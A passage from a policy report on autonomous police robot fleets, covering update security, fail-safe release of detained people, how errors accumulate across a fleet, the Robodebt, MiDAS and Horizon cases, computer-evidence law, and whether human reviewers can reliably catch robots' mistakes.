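To block updates from impostors, the operator digitally signs each update with a secret key, and the robots reject any update whose signature doesn't match. But a signature shows only who approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. The faulty CrowdStrike file came from CrowdStrike itself, so a signature would not have stopped it. Anyone who steals the signing key can send the fleet any update they want, and an operator who loses the key may be unable to send a repair. Requiring several keys makes theft harder but slows down emergency updates. If each robot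 has its own login key, a thief who copies one can't use it to access the others.

Local limits are built into each robot, and the central server can't override them. A robot might stop issuing fines after 20 in an hour until a person has checked them, or its motor might be too weak to crush someone's arm. These limits restrict the damage even if the rule base is wrong or an attacker controls the server. However, a limit on fines could also stop a robot from dealing with a real surge in offences, such as illegal parking around a stadium. Limits can also cause a failure that affects many robots at once. If every robot asks for help after 20 fines, a mapping error could send hundreds of requests to the control room at the same time, much as happened to Waymo's staff when the traffic lights went dark.

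The city therefore also needs enough people to deal with many faulty robots at once. SFMTA asked regulators to require robotaxi companies to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to rehearse them with city agencies if asked. For police robots, this would mean paying trained staff who have little to do on most days, which would reduce the savings that made the robots attractive.

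### When a faulty robot is holding someone

Designers usually give a machine a safe state, which it enters when it detects a fault. For a robot alone on a pavement, the safe state could be to stop moving, turn on a light and call for help. Stopping is less safe if the robot is in the way of a fire engine, but moving aside can be worse. The Cruise car moved aside when its software had not registered the woman underneath it.

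The choice is hardest for a robot that is holding a person. If it keeps its grip, the person may struggle to breathe or be unable to escape a fire or an approaching car. If it lets go, a man it has just pulled away from his victim can attack her again. Designers of electric door locks face a similar choice. Locks on fire exits usually open when the power fails, while those on prison cells usually stay locked because staff are there to open them by hand.

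A street robot has no such staff beside it, so release is usually the better choice. The police can look for a suspect who gets away, particularly if the robot has recorded a face or name, but they can't undo a death. A robot with a serious fault may also be wrong about why it detained the person. It could open its grip slowly so the person doesn't fall, and use its loudspeaker to warn people nearby.

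The grip's release should work even when the robot's software has failed. A spring could open the grip when the power goes off, and a simple timer could open it if the main computer stops responding. Every robot should also have a handle that a paramedic or passer-by can pull, though a suspect's friends could pull it too. If each robot's grip opens whenever that robot fails, someone who could crash the whole fleet would free everyone it was holding.

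Keeping hold of people would be worse in a failure as long as CrowdStrike's. If 100 robots were holding people when the fleet crashed, and the city repaired them at the same rate as the computers in the CrowdStrike failure, up to three would still be holding someone five days later. In practice, firefighters would cut people free much sooner, but they would have to find 100 robots across the city during an emergency.

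For the few people who would be dangerous if released, the practical solution is to keep an officer close enough to take over within a minute or two. A city that can't do this should not let its robots hold people at all.

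## Finding, stopping and undoing errors

When a robot enforcer wrongly fines, detains or injures someone, its operator has to find the cause, prevent the error from recurring and put right the harm. Police forces often do this badly, but many people in and around a force can notice a mistake. A robot fleet without human oversight would need something to replace most of those people.

### From a complaint to a repaired rule

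Suppose a council lets disabled drivers park on Harbour Street, and on Monday morning an editor accidentally deletes that exemption from the central rule base. Every robot that passes now fines those drivers. A full correction has seven steps:

| Step | Who does it in human policing | What a fleet would need |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The officer, a colleague, the person stopped or a defence lawyer | An easy way to complain, regular checks and alerts for unusual patterns |
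| Halt it | A sergeant or police chief | Somebody on duty with the power to switch off a rule |
| Trace the cause | Supervisors and internal investigators | Stored sensor data, and a record of the software and rules in use |
| Identify everyone affected | Lawyers and clerks who search old case files | A search for every case that used the faulty rule |
| Reverse the harm | Prosecutors, courts and the finance office | Automatic refunds and corrected records, with courts for the rest |
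| Repair the rule | Police chiefs and trainers | Programmers and lawyers who edit the rule base |
| Check the repair | Inspectors and supervisors | Tests on old cases by people who did not write the repair |

A human officer can sometimes notice, stop and reverse an error within a minute. She might start writing a ticket on Harbour Street, see the disabled permit and tear the ticket up before anyone else hears about it. If a robot sends the ticket by post, the first person to notice the error may be the driver, who might not open the letter for a week.

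To stop the error, the council could suspend fines on Harbour Street, all parking fines or the whole fleet. Suspending one rule lets the robots continue their other work, but the council must first know which rule is wrong. Until then, it has to switch off more than necessary or accept more wrongful fines.

A robot fleet should be much better than a police force at identifying the people affected by an error, because it stores each fine with the version of the rule used to issue it. An officer who misremembers the law leaves no such record, especially of people she stopped and then let go.

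Even with computer records, this step can be slow. NS&I, a savings provider backed by the British Treasury, found that when customers died, its searches had missed some of their accounts. LBC's *NS&I says more than £3m paid to estates so far* reports that NS&I corrected the process for new claims in January 2026 but expects to finish compensating past claims only in the first half of 2027. In March it estimated that 37,500 estates with £476 million might be affected, but has since reduced this to just under 30,300 estates with up to £181.9 million. The more thorough searches also took longer, so bereaved families waited up to eight weeks for a reply until NS&I trained more staff.

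### How quickly wrongful acts add up

A simple formula gives the number of people a fault will affect:

Wrongful acts = units × encounters an hour × error share × hours until stopped

If 1,000 robots each have 10 encounters an hour and a fault makes them act wrongly in 5 per cent of those encounters, they will make 500 errors an hour. If the operator takes 6 hours to stop them, they will make 3,000. One officer whose false belief caused errors at the same rate would make 3 in those 6 hours, and would need 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work, to make 3,000.

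The number of hours is the hardest part of the formula to predict, because it depends on how soon somebody notices. Rare errors usually last longest. Suppose one wronged person in 100 complains, and the operator recognises a pattern after 20 similar complaints. The robots will then commit about 2,000 wrongful acts before anybody recognises the pattern, however rare the error is, but the time this takes varies enormously:

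| Share of encounters with the error | Wrongful acts an hour | Time until 20 complaints |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 4 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | About 8 days |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | About 2.3 years |

In practice, a rare error would probably affect more people than this. If the fleet also attracts ten unrelated complaints an hour, the 20 complaints about the rarest error would arrive about six weeks apart, among some 200,000 others. A clerk who reads them that far apart has little reason to connect them.

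Random checks help with common errors but not much with rare ones. If reviewers look at 100 fines a day and the fault affects one fine in 10,000, they will see an example about once every 100 days, and may take it for a one-off. Testing the exceptions directly would work better. After every edit, the council could run the software on a set of invented cases, including a disabled driver on Harbour Street, and check whether any result had changed. That would catch the deleted exemption on Monday morning, though it wouldn't catch an exception that nobody had thought to include.

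The formula assumes that the operator will act once it notices an error. Three government systems that wrongly accused many people suggest that correction often fails at this step.

### Australia's Robodebt

From 2015, Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, used a scheme popularly called Robodebt to find people it had overpaid in benefits. The scheme compared the income people had reported each fortnight with the annual income in tax office records. If the two did not match and the person did not explain why, it divided the annual figure evenly across the year.

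Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the calculation would show A$13,000 of unreported income over her 13 fortnights on benefits. She could disprove the debt with payslips, if she still had them, but Centrelink had shifted that work onto her.

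The arithmetic was correct and the software did what its designers intended, but the legal assumption behind it was wrong because benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight. In July 2023, a Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard from the families of people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

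The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging of this kind was not lawful, yet the proposal that went to cabinet said that no new legislation was needed. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal these rulings to the higher level of the tribunal, where decisions were public. People who appealed could win their own cases, but Centrelink kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

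With help from a legal aid organisation, Deanna Amato finally took her case to the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averages alone. When the court approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this, which it agreed to refund, and the settlement added A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025, after the commission showed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

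### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013, partly to detect fraud. It looked for differences between what claimants and their employers had reported. Like Robodebt, it could spread a worker's earnings over weeks when they had earned nothing.

MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person had stopped using after finding a job. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could record a finding of fraud without human involvement. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds. Some people first learned of the accusation when their refund did not arrive.

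Robert Charette reported the results of the agency's own review in IEEE Spectrum in 2018. Of the 40,195 fraud findings that the software made alone, 85 per cent, or about 34,000, were wrong. Staff had some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

Most of the people who raised the alarm were claimants and their lawyers. A legal centre and a trade union sued in the spring of 2015, and later that year the agency ended the fully automatic findings, which had run for nearly two years. Until then, most of the people who could have exposed the error did not know about it, and the system treated their silence as grounds for a fraud finding. The agency had also cut much of its staff, so people who tried to complain struggled to reach anyone.

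By 2017 the agency had refunded about $21 million. Claimants also wanted compensation for the harm, and the state resisted them in court for years before agreeing to pay $20 million in 2022.

### The Post Office and Horizon

Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, sometimes reported money missing from British post offices when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded that the subpostmasters who ran the branches make up the difference, and it prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Rowe, in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*, reports that more than 700 branch managers were convicted between 1999 and 2015. Lloyd, in *Post Office scandal*, reports that about 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, including in cases that other authorities brought. Some went to prison, some lost everything they owned, and some killed themselves.

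Subpostmasters complained about Horizon from its first years. Many later said that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble, which kept their complaints separate. In May 2009 Computer Weekly told the stories of seven of them (*Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*). The Post Office later hired independent investigators, Second Sight, who found problems with the system. It dismissed them in 2015. When 555 subpostmasters sued, the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and compared the Post Office's denials to maintaining that the earth is flat.

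The Post Office had its own reasons not to look too hard for errors. It was the supposed victim of the thefts, the investigator and usually the prosecutor, and admitting one serious fault would have cast doubt on hundreds of convictions. A police force that owned a fleet of robots would be in a similar position whenever somebody appealed.

Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions all at once in 2024. By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 people, an average of roughly £120,000, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Payments also went to many people who had not been convicted. Of the £1,666 million paid by 31 July 2026, £1,026 million went through a scheme for people who had covered shortfalls, according to the government's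 *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

The subpostmasters' redress schemes have themselves needed correcting. Alan Bates, who led the subpostmasters' campaign, called the scheme for those who sued a "mess" (Payne, 2025, *Which are the subpostmaster redress schemes and what criticism have they faced?*). In October 2026 the government announced a new review for people who had accepted a fixed payment of £75,000 and now think it was too low. It also ordered an investigation of the software that post offices used before Horizon. A 2024 report found that one such program, Capture, which dates from 1992, was probably faulty too.

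### The presumption that a computer was working

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). The prosecution has to prove that the software was sound only if the defendant shows that it may have been faulty.

Until 2000, the rule was the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not accept a document produced by a computer as evidence unless someone showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal the section, and the present rule later replaced it. Prosecutors no longer had to prove that every breathalyser and till had worked.

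Defendants have difficulty proving a fault because the evidence is usually inside the system, and the operator controls access to it. A subpostmaster could say that she had taken no money, but she could not inspect Fujitsu's error logs. Someone accused by a police robot would face the same problem. The driver whose dashcam exposed the English speed camera fault was unusual because he had his own record.

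Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence closed on 15 April 2025. In February 2026, *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), by the legal charity JUSTICE, supported an amendment that would make computer evidence pass a test before a court could use it. The amendment, quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have brought back section 69. By the time the House of Lords debated a redrafted version on 10 March, the government had its own plan, which by peers' accounts would change the rules of criminal procedure but leave the presumption in place.

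In that debate, Lord Keen, for the opposition, complained that the government had already had enough time to consider the responses. Baroness Kidron called the plan a "quick fix" and asked how a person could challenge a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. The bill has since become the Victims and Courts Act 2026, according to UK Parliament's records. A week after the debate, the courts minister Sarah Sackman was asked about automated enforcement. She said that magistrates and judges must ensure that juries hear only admissible evidence (Westminster Brief, *Automated Enforcement Technology*, 2026), but this does not help a defendant if the court presumes that the machine was right.

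Lawmakers would also have to decide which parts of a robot's evidence any reform covers. The ministry wants to include evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, but to exclude anything a device merely captures or records, such as video and breathalyser readings. The reform would then not cover a robot's video of a man behind a supermarket, but would presumably cover its finding that he was holding a knife. It might or might not cover the robot's measurement of a car's speed, which resembles a breathalyser reading but may depend on a lot of software.

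Even section 69 would not be enough for a modern robot. *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both the old section and the present rule are out of date because criminal justice increasingly uses probabilistic AI. A face-recognition system can be working properly and still match the wrong person, so a court also needs to know how often it is wrong in conditions like those of the case.

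### Notice, reasons, records and a hearing

The American law professor Danielle Citron anticipated many of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Due process is the constitutional principle that a government must use fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property. Citron argued that automated systems were weakening this protection because they both decide individual cases and, in effect, make new rules. In Colorado, for instance, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system without a vote or public comment.

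She wanted people to get proper notice of a decision, including the reasons for it. A notice reading only "parking offence, £70" would be almost useless to the disabled driver on Harbour Street. He would know exactly what to dispute if it added "no exemption for disabled permits applies on this street". The notice also has to reach him, and the main failure in Michigan was that notices did not reach people. A fleet could be programmed not to collect any fine until it has evidence that the person received the notice.

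A finding is harder to explain when a learned model made it. The robot can report that it saw a knife, but the model that recognised the knife works with millions of numbers, and an explanation written by another program may not describe how the model reached its result. The original images, the model's known error rate and the robot's other evidence would probably be more useful to the accused person.

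Citron also proposed audit trails, records that show which facts and rules the system used at each step. An appeal officer could use them to find out whether an error came from the data, the code or the law. For a robot fleet, a complete trail would include video of many people who had done nothing wrong, so the city would need to delete most of it quickly. Deleting it too soon, though, would make rare errors impossible to trace. The city might reasonably compromise by deleting footage of passers-by within days but keeping every record used to decide on a fine or detention until the time for appeals has passed.

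Citron wanted officials at hearings to explain how far they had relied on the computer, because people tend to trust its answers too readily. Letting someone bring in an expert to examine the software may seem too expensive for a £70 fine. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the cost to the government. Citron pointed out that software changes this calculation, because an expert who finds a fault in one case may prevent the same mistake in thousands of others.

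That benefit depends on the operator applying the result to everyone. Some people won at the Australian tribunal, but Centrelink treated each defeat as settling only that case. When an appeal shows that a rule or a model is wrong, the operator of any fleet should have to suspend it, search for similar cases and publish the result. It should also cancel those cases itself, because hearing 3,000 people for half an hour each would take one full-time official most of a year.

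### Harms that a refund can't reverse

A wrongful fine is one of the easiest harms to reverse, because the council can return the money with interest and delete the record. If the robots issue 3,000 wrongful fines of £100 before somebody stops them, the council refunds £300,000 plus interest. Nobody can return the time people lose to wrongful detention. If the robots wrongly put 3,000 people in cells for a night, those people lose more than eight years of freedom between them.

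A fine can also lead to harms that are harder to reverse. Someone who loses wages to a false debt may miss the rent and then lose their home. Some of the people MiDAS wrongly accused went bankrupt. Robodebt and Horizon both began with demands for money, and governments later found it easier to repay the money than to undo the other harms.

A city can keep many penalties reversible by delaying them. It could wait 28 days before collecting a fine, and longer if the person appeals, so that most errors are found before anybody pays. For someone who can't afford to lose £100 even for a month, this is much better than a prompt refund. The delay also gives the city time to find faults that appear only in certain weather or on certain days.

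A robot can't wait 28 days before detaining someone or using force. By the time anyone notices a mistake, the person has spent the night in a cell or been forced to the ground, so stopping the robots quickly protects only the next person. The operator therefore has to prevent these errors before the robot acts, and tolerate a much lower error rate. A city could accept a fault in parking fines for an afternoon because it can refund everyone, but the same fault in arrests would be unacceptable even for ten minutes.

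### Is it easier to correct a fleet than a police force?

Supporters of robot police can fairly reply that once engineers have found a fault, they can repair every robot in the fleet within minutes. A police force that has taught its officers the wrong rule may need years to retrain them, and some will go on using the old one because they resent the correction or forget it.

Whether this makes a fleet safer depends on how many officers would have made the same mistake. Suppose that 1,000 officers and 1,000 robots have the same number of encounters. If a share *p* of the officers hold a false belief for a time *T*, the officers do as much harm as a whole fleet that has the same fault for a time of *p* × *T*. A fleet therefore does less harm only if its operator stops the fault sooner than that. If a false belief lasts two years among officers, the limits are:

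| Officers with the same false belief | The fleet does less harm if its operator stops the fault within |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 2 years |
| 100 | 73 days |
| 10 | About a week |
| 1 | About 18 hours |

The reply is therefore strongest for mistakes that officers share, such as those from a bad training course or a misreading of a new statute, and weak for one officer's odd misunderstanding. If each robot deals with ten times as many people as an officer, its operator has only a tenth of the time to correct an error before it affects the same number of people.

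This comparison counts time from the start of the fault, including the months or years before anybody admits it. In the three cases, this delay mattered far more than the repair. Centrelink could have stopped averaging people's income at any time, but took more than four years to do so. Michigan took almost two. Horizon's faults were still in dispute 20 years after the first branches began using it. Updates that take seconds would not have shortened any of these delays by much.

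A central repair works best for a fault that causes obvious trouble, such as fining every ambulance, because the operator has no reason to deny the fault and can easily test whether the repair worked. It works less well when the fault makes money for the operator, affects people who rarely complain, or would cast doubt on old convictions. The repair can also introduce a new fault in every robot at once, so even an urgent repair may need a staged rollout.

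The organisation that runs a fleet should therefore not be the only one with the power to halt it. A court, an ombudsman or a regulator could also have the power to suspend a rule, with direct access to the complaints and the audit trail. It would sometimes suspend a correct rule, and some offenders would escape a fine while it checked. For parking fines, the city could easily tolerate this.

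## Whether human supervisors could catch the mistakes

The usual remedy for these failures is to have people approve the robots' decisions, or watch the robots and step in when something goes wrong. Suppose a city has 1,000 robots that each make 10 decisions an hour, and 20 people to review them. Each reviewer would get 500 decisions an hour, which leaves about 7 seconds per decision. Steve Silva, the officer who checked Modesto's red-light cases, spent about four and a half minutes on each. At his pace, the city would need 750 reviewers on duty whenever the robots were working.

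A reviewer can see in seven seconds that a photograph is blurred or shows the wrong vehicle. She doesn't have time to watch a 30-second clip, and she won't discover that the council gave the street a new exemption last week.

### One person, many robots

A city could save labour by having each person supervise several robots and deal only with those that need help. Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the fan-out, and a simple estimate of it is:

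Fan-out = 1 + (time a robot can work alone ÷ time it then needs from a person)

If each robot can work alone for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of attention, one supervisor can handle 21 robots. Robotaxi companies rely on similar arithmetic. In November 2023 Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and its cars got remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At 3 per cent, 20 cars need 60 per cent of one assistant's time.

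That is only an average, and requests can arrive together, as Waymo's did when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark. A police robot may also make a mistake without requesting help. A stuck taxi's software can detect that the car isn't moving and send a request, but if a robot's software classifies an umbrella as a rifle with 99 per cent confidence, nothing triggers a request and the supervisor never looks at the case.

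### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer might approve a fine because the software reported a phone, although the picture shows a wallet. She might also overlook an assault because the software raised no alarm.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can check the answers. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, they gave the right rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, that share fell to about 20 per cent for the least experienced radiologists and 46 per cent for the most experienced.

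Experience gave better protection against the AI's mistakes in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, which had marked harmless features as aneurysms on some of them. Inexperienced readers rated the falsely marked scans unremarkable 63 per cent of the time without the AI and 23 per cent of the time with it. The very experienced readers' rate didn't change, though each group gave only 30 ratings of those scans. A city trying to save money would probably not staff its review room with very experienced people.

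AI advice can still help on average. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. But a city employs supervisors for the cases where the robot is wrong, and those are the cases where seeing the AI's answer made the X-ray readers less accurate.

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which members of the public followed incorrect advice from an algorithm in 9 per cent of trials, and West Point cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Reviewers like these would cancel many valid fines, which is less serious than approving a wrongful arrest but would remove some of the benefit of the robots.

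Supervisors catch more mistakes when they have their own information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare hotline whose software had shown staff some miscalculated risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, probably because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The paper cites research suggesting that time pressure makes people rely more on a machine and that accountability makes them rely on it less. A reviewer with seven seconds and only the robot's own video would be in a much worse position than the hotline staff.

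Human supervisors can fail to prevent deadly mistakes when they have little time to decide. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down a passenger jet, killing all 290 people on board. Jones (2015) writes in *The Ironies of Automation Law* that the ship's automated system first identified the plane as an enemy and that nobody in the crew was willing to challenge it. The US Navy's investigation put more weight on the crew, who reported that the plane was descending when the ship's data showed it climbing.

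### Checking a face match

Face recognition offers more direct evidence, because police reviewers already check its matches. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed each of 801 untrained people 12 pairs of good-quality photographs. Nine pairs showed different people whom a commercial system would have matched, and three showed the same person. The participants had no time limit and did not see the system's result.

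Reviewers in the experiment wrongly accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches that appear only at looser settings, but 21 per cent of those that still appear at a strict one. A strict system makes few mistakes, and they involve people who look very much alike. A city should still choose the strict setting. In a million comparisons between strangers, the loosest setting tested would produce about 1,000 false matches, of which reviewers would accept roughly 90 at the rates in the experiment. A strict setting would produce about 10, of which they would accept about two.

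The reviewers also failed to confirm a third of the true matches. Edakoth and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may have leaned towards answering "different" because most of the pairs showed different people. The four suppliers' systems were about equally accurate, but at strict settings reviewers wrongly accepted matches from one system at almost twice the rate of another. A city that compared only the software's accuracy could therefore buy the system whose mistakes its staff were least able to catch.

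Police reviewers would usually have worse photographs and would know what the machine had decided. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they really were.

### Does supervising wear people down?

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As a machine does more of a job, its operators get less practice, but they must still take over when it fails, often when the job is hardest. An officer who has spent five years approving robots' stops may have forgotten how to judge a tense encounter on the street.

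*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. It argues that "oversight degrades the overseer" because users approve so many requests that they stop reading them closely (approval fatigue) and gradually lose the skills they need to spot a mistake. If a supplier retrained police robots on the cases that reviewers had approved, every wrongful stop that a tired reviewer let through would also become a training example of correct behaviour.

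The evidence on lost skill is mixed. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of examinations in which they found a particular type of growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared only these two periods, so something else may have caused the fall.

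A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The inexperienced doctors found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9 per cent of examinations before, 39.5 per cent with the AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the before and after results were about the same for both inexperienced and experienced doctors. But these doctors performed every examination themselves, even with the AI switched on. A reviewer who only approves a robot's decisions gets much less practice.

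Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper and did not run an experiment, and much of the recent evidence they cite concerns chatbots and software that writes code. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most empirical work on oversight uses artificial tasks in controlled studies, and that research in real settings is only beginning. Nobody can yet say how quickly the reviewers of a robot fleet would tire or lose their skills.

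A city could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by planting known errors among the real cases, one of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues suggest. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of luggage. Planting five errors among each reviewer's 500 decisions an hour would give 40 test results per reviewer in an eight-hour shift. A reviewer who missed ten of them would need a break or different work. The test covers only the kinds of error the city thought to plant, so a reviewer could score perfectly and still approve every fine issued under a faulty rule.

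Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A reviewer looking at the robot's photograph of a driver would write down what the driver was holding before learning that the software had reported a phone. This takes longer, so it's impractical when a reviewer makes one decision every seven seconds.

### Green's case against relying on supervisors

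Ben Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require oversight to be "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume, without good evidence, that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

He argues that supervising an algorithm is harder than making the original decision. Governments often buy an algorithm because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes. Explaining the algorithm's answers doesn't reliably help, because explanations can make people trust wrong answers more. Letting people overrule the algorithm doesn't reliably help either. American judges, for example, have often overruled algorithmic recommendations to release defendants, and some have treated Black defendants more harshly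 than white defendants with the same risk score.

Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. A council worried about wrongful arrests might approve a robot fleet once the police promise that an officer will check every arrest. If the officer can't catch the errors, the council has dropped its objection without making anyone safer. Green adds that the policies shift blame from the people who chose the system to the person supervising it.

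Green wants a government agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision at all, and to prove that the proposed human oversight works before using the algorithm. The agency would first test the oversight in experiments with ordinary people, then with the staff who would do the work, and keep monitoring those staff after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Some uses would be banned however well the oversight worked.

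He would base an algorithm's role on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. He would let a well-tested speed camera work largely by itself. A decision to use force needs a lot of discretion, so he would leave it mostly or entirely to people, even if the software were excellent.

Green's claim that people can't reliably oversee algorithms is too broad, because people can often catch errors in simple checks of fact. The untrained reviewers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment caught roughly 80 to 90 per cent of false face matches. Breast cancer screening provides better evidence. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, described by Sánchez, radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. The false-alarm rate in an interim analysis was the same, and the workload fell by 44 per cent.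 Those radiologists were specialists examining medical images, without the pressure of a suspect or a gathering crowd.

These results weaken Green's general claim but support his proposal, because they show that whether reviewers catch mistakes depends on the task. Before a city relied on its 20 reviewers, it could give them a day of real robot footage at the planned speed, with some wrong decisions mixed in, and count how many they missed. It should decide beforehand how many misses would stop the project, because after paying for 1,000 robots it would be tempted to accept any score.

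### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, including those for several police uses, so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, supervisors must be able to monitor, interpret and override such a system, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. These duties will apply to those police uses from 2 December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* notes. The Act doesn't limit how many decisions each supervisor oversees or require a person to approve each one.

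It is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two of the untrained reviewers from the face-matching experiment did this at a strict setting, and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 4 per cent of false matches would get past both, compared with 21 per cent for one reviewer. But both would confirm only about 45 per cent of the true matches. In practice more false matches would get through, because both reviewers would see the same resemblance. Trained reviewers should pass fewer false matches and confirm more true ones.

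EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check for law enforcement and border control if they consider it disproportionate. According to an explanatory passage of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two people can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries may be enough to record their checks. Two officers in the same office could therefore satisfy the rule by each clicking a button, provided both had actually done the check.

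Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers how police in the EU use personal data, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them (*CHAPTER II Principles*, 2020). EU or national law can authorise exceptions, but must then provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention. A parliament could therefore allow robots to issue traffic fines by themselves as long as drivers could ask a person to review their case.

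Green thinks that a right of this kind protects few people, because they must know about it and act on it after the harm has begun. He also points out that the word "solely" makes the ban easy to evade, since on a literal reading any token human involvement exempts a decision. The British data regulator rejects that reading of similar wording in the EU's general data protection law, and says that rubber-stamping doesn't count as human involvement. A court might have to decide whether a seven-second review is more than rubber-stamping.

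### Better uses for the same reviewers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, treats human oversight as one of several layers of safety because oversight can't deal with every risk. A city can also choose which of the 10,000 decisions an hour its 20 reviewers check.

| Design | Faults it would catch | Faults it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before serious acts only | The robot is about to detain a lookalike or shock someone holding an umbrella | Wrongful fines, and serious acts that the software classes as minor |
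| Random audit | A faulty rule that affects many ordinary cases | Rare faults, and one-off mistakes outside the sample |
| Independent review after the fact | A misreading of the law, or a pattern across several districts | Harm that nobody reports |
| Stop command held outside the police | An unlawful order, or a fault that the police won't admit | Anything its holder doesn't know about |

If one decision in 200 involves detention or force, and the 20 reviewers have to approve only those, they would get 50 an hour and have an average of 24 minutes for each decision. A reviewer could read the record of the emergency call, question the person through the robot's loudspeaker and look at other cameras. Few street encounters can wait 24 minutes, but even two minutes would be much better than seven seconds. In the car-park example, the robot had less than five seconds once the man ran towards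 the bus stop. The city would have to decide in advance what the robot may do without a reviewer's answer. It could let the robot shield the woman but not shock the man, and accept that this would sometimes fail to protect someone.

The reviewers would see only the acts that the robots proposed. If a robot rolled past a man having a heart attack because its software had classified him as drunk, the reviewers would receive no request. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, has proposed stricter rules for police robots. Human operators would decide where the robots patrol and how they interact with people, and every command would be recorded automatically. A city that followed those rules could not run the autonomous fleet described in this report.

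For ordinary fines, an audit makes better use of people than instant approval. If the 20 reviewers spent ten minutes on each case, they could examine 960 of the 80,000 decisions made in an eight-hour day. A fault that affects 1 per cent of decisions would appear in nearly ten of those cases, but a random audit would seldom catch a rare fault. Ten minutes is long enough to look up the current law and telephone the driver. Without those steps, the auditors would approve the disabled drivers' fines on Harbour Street, because the video would match the robot's report. They should also check some of the people the robots ignored, or they would never find a missed offence.

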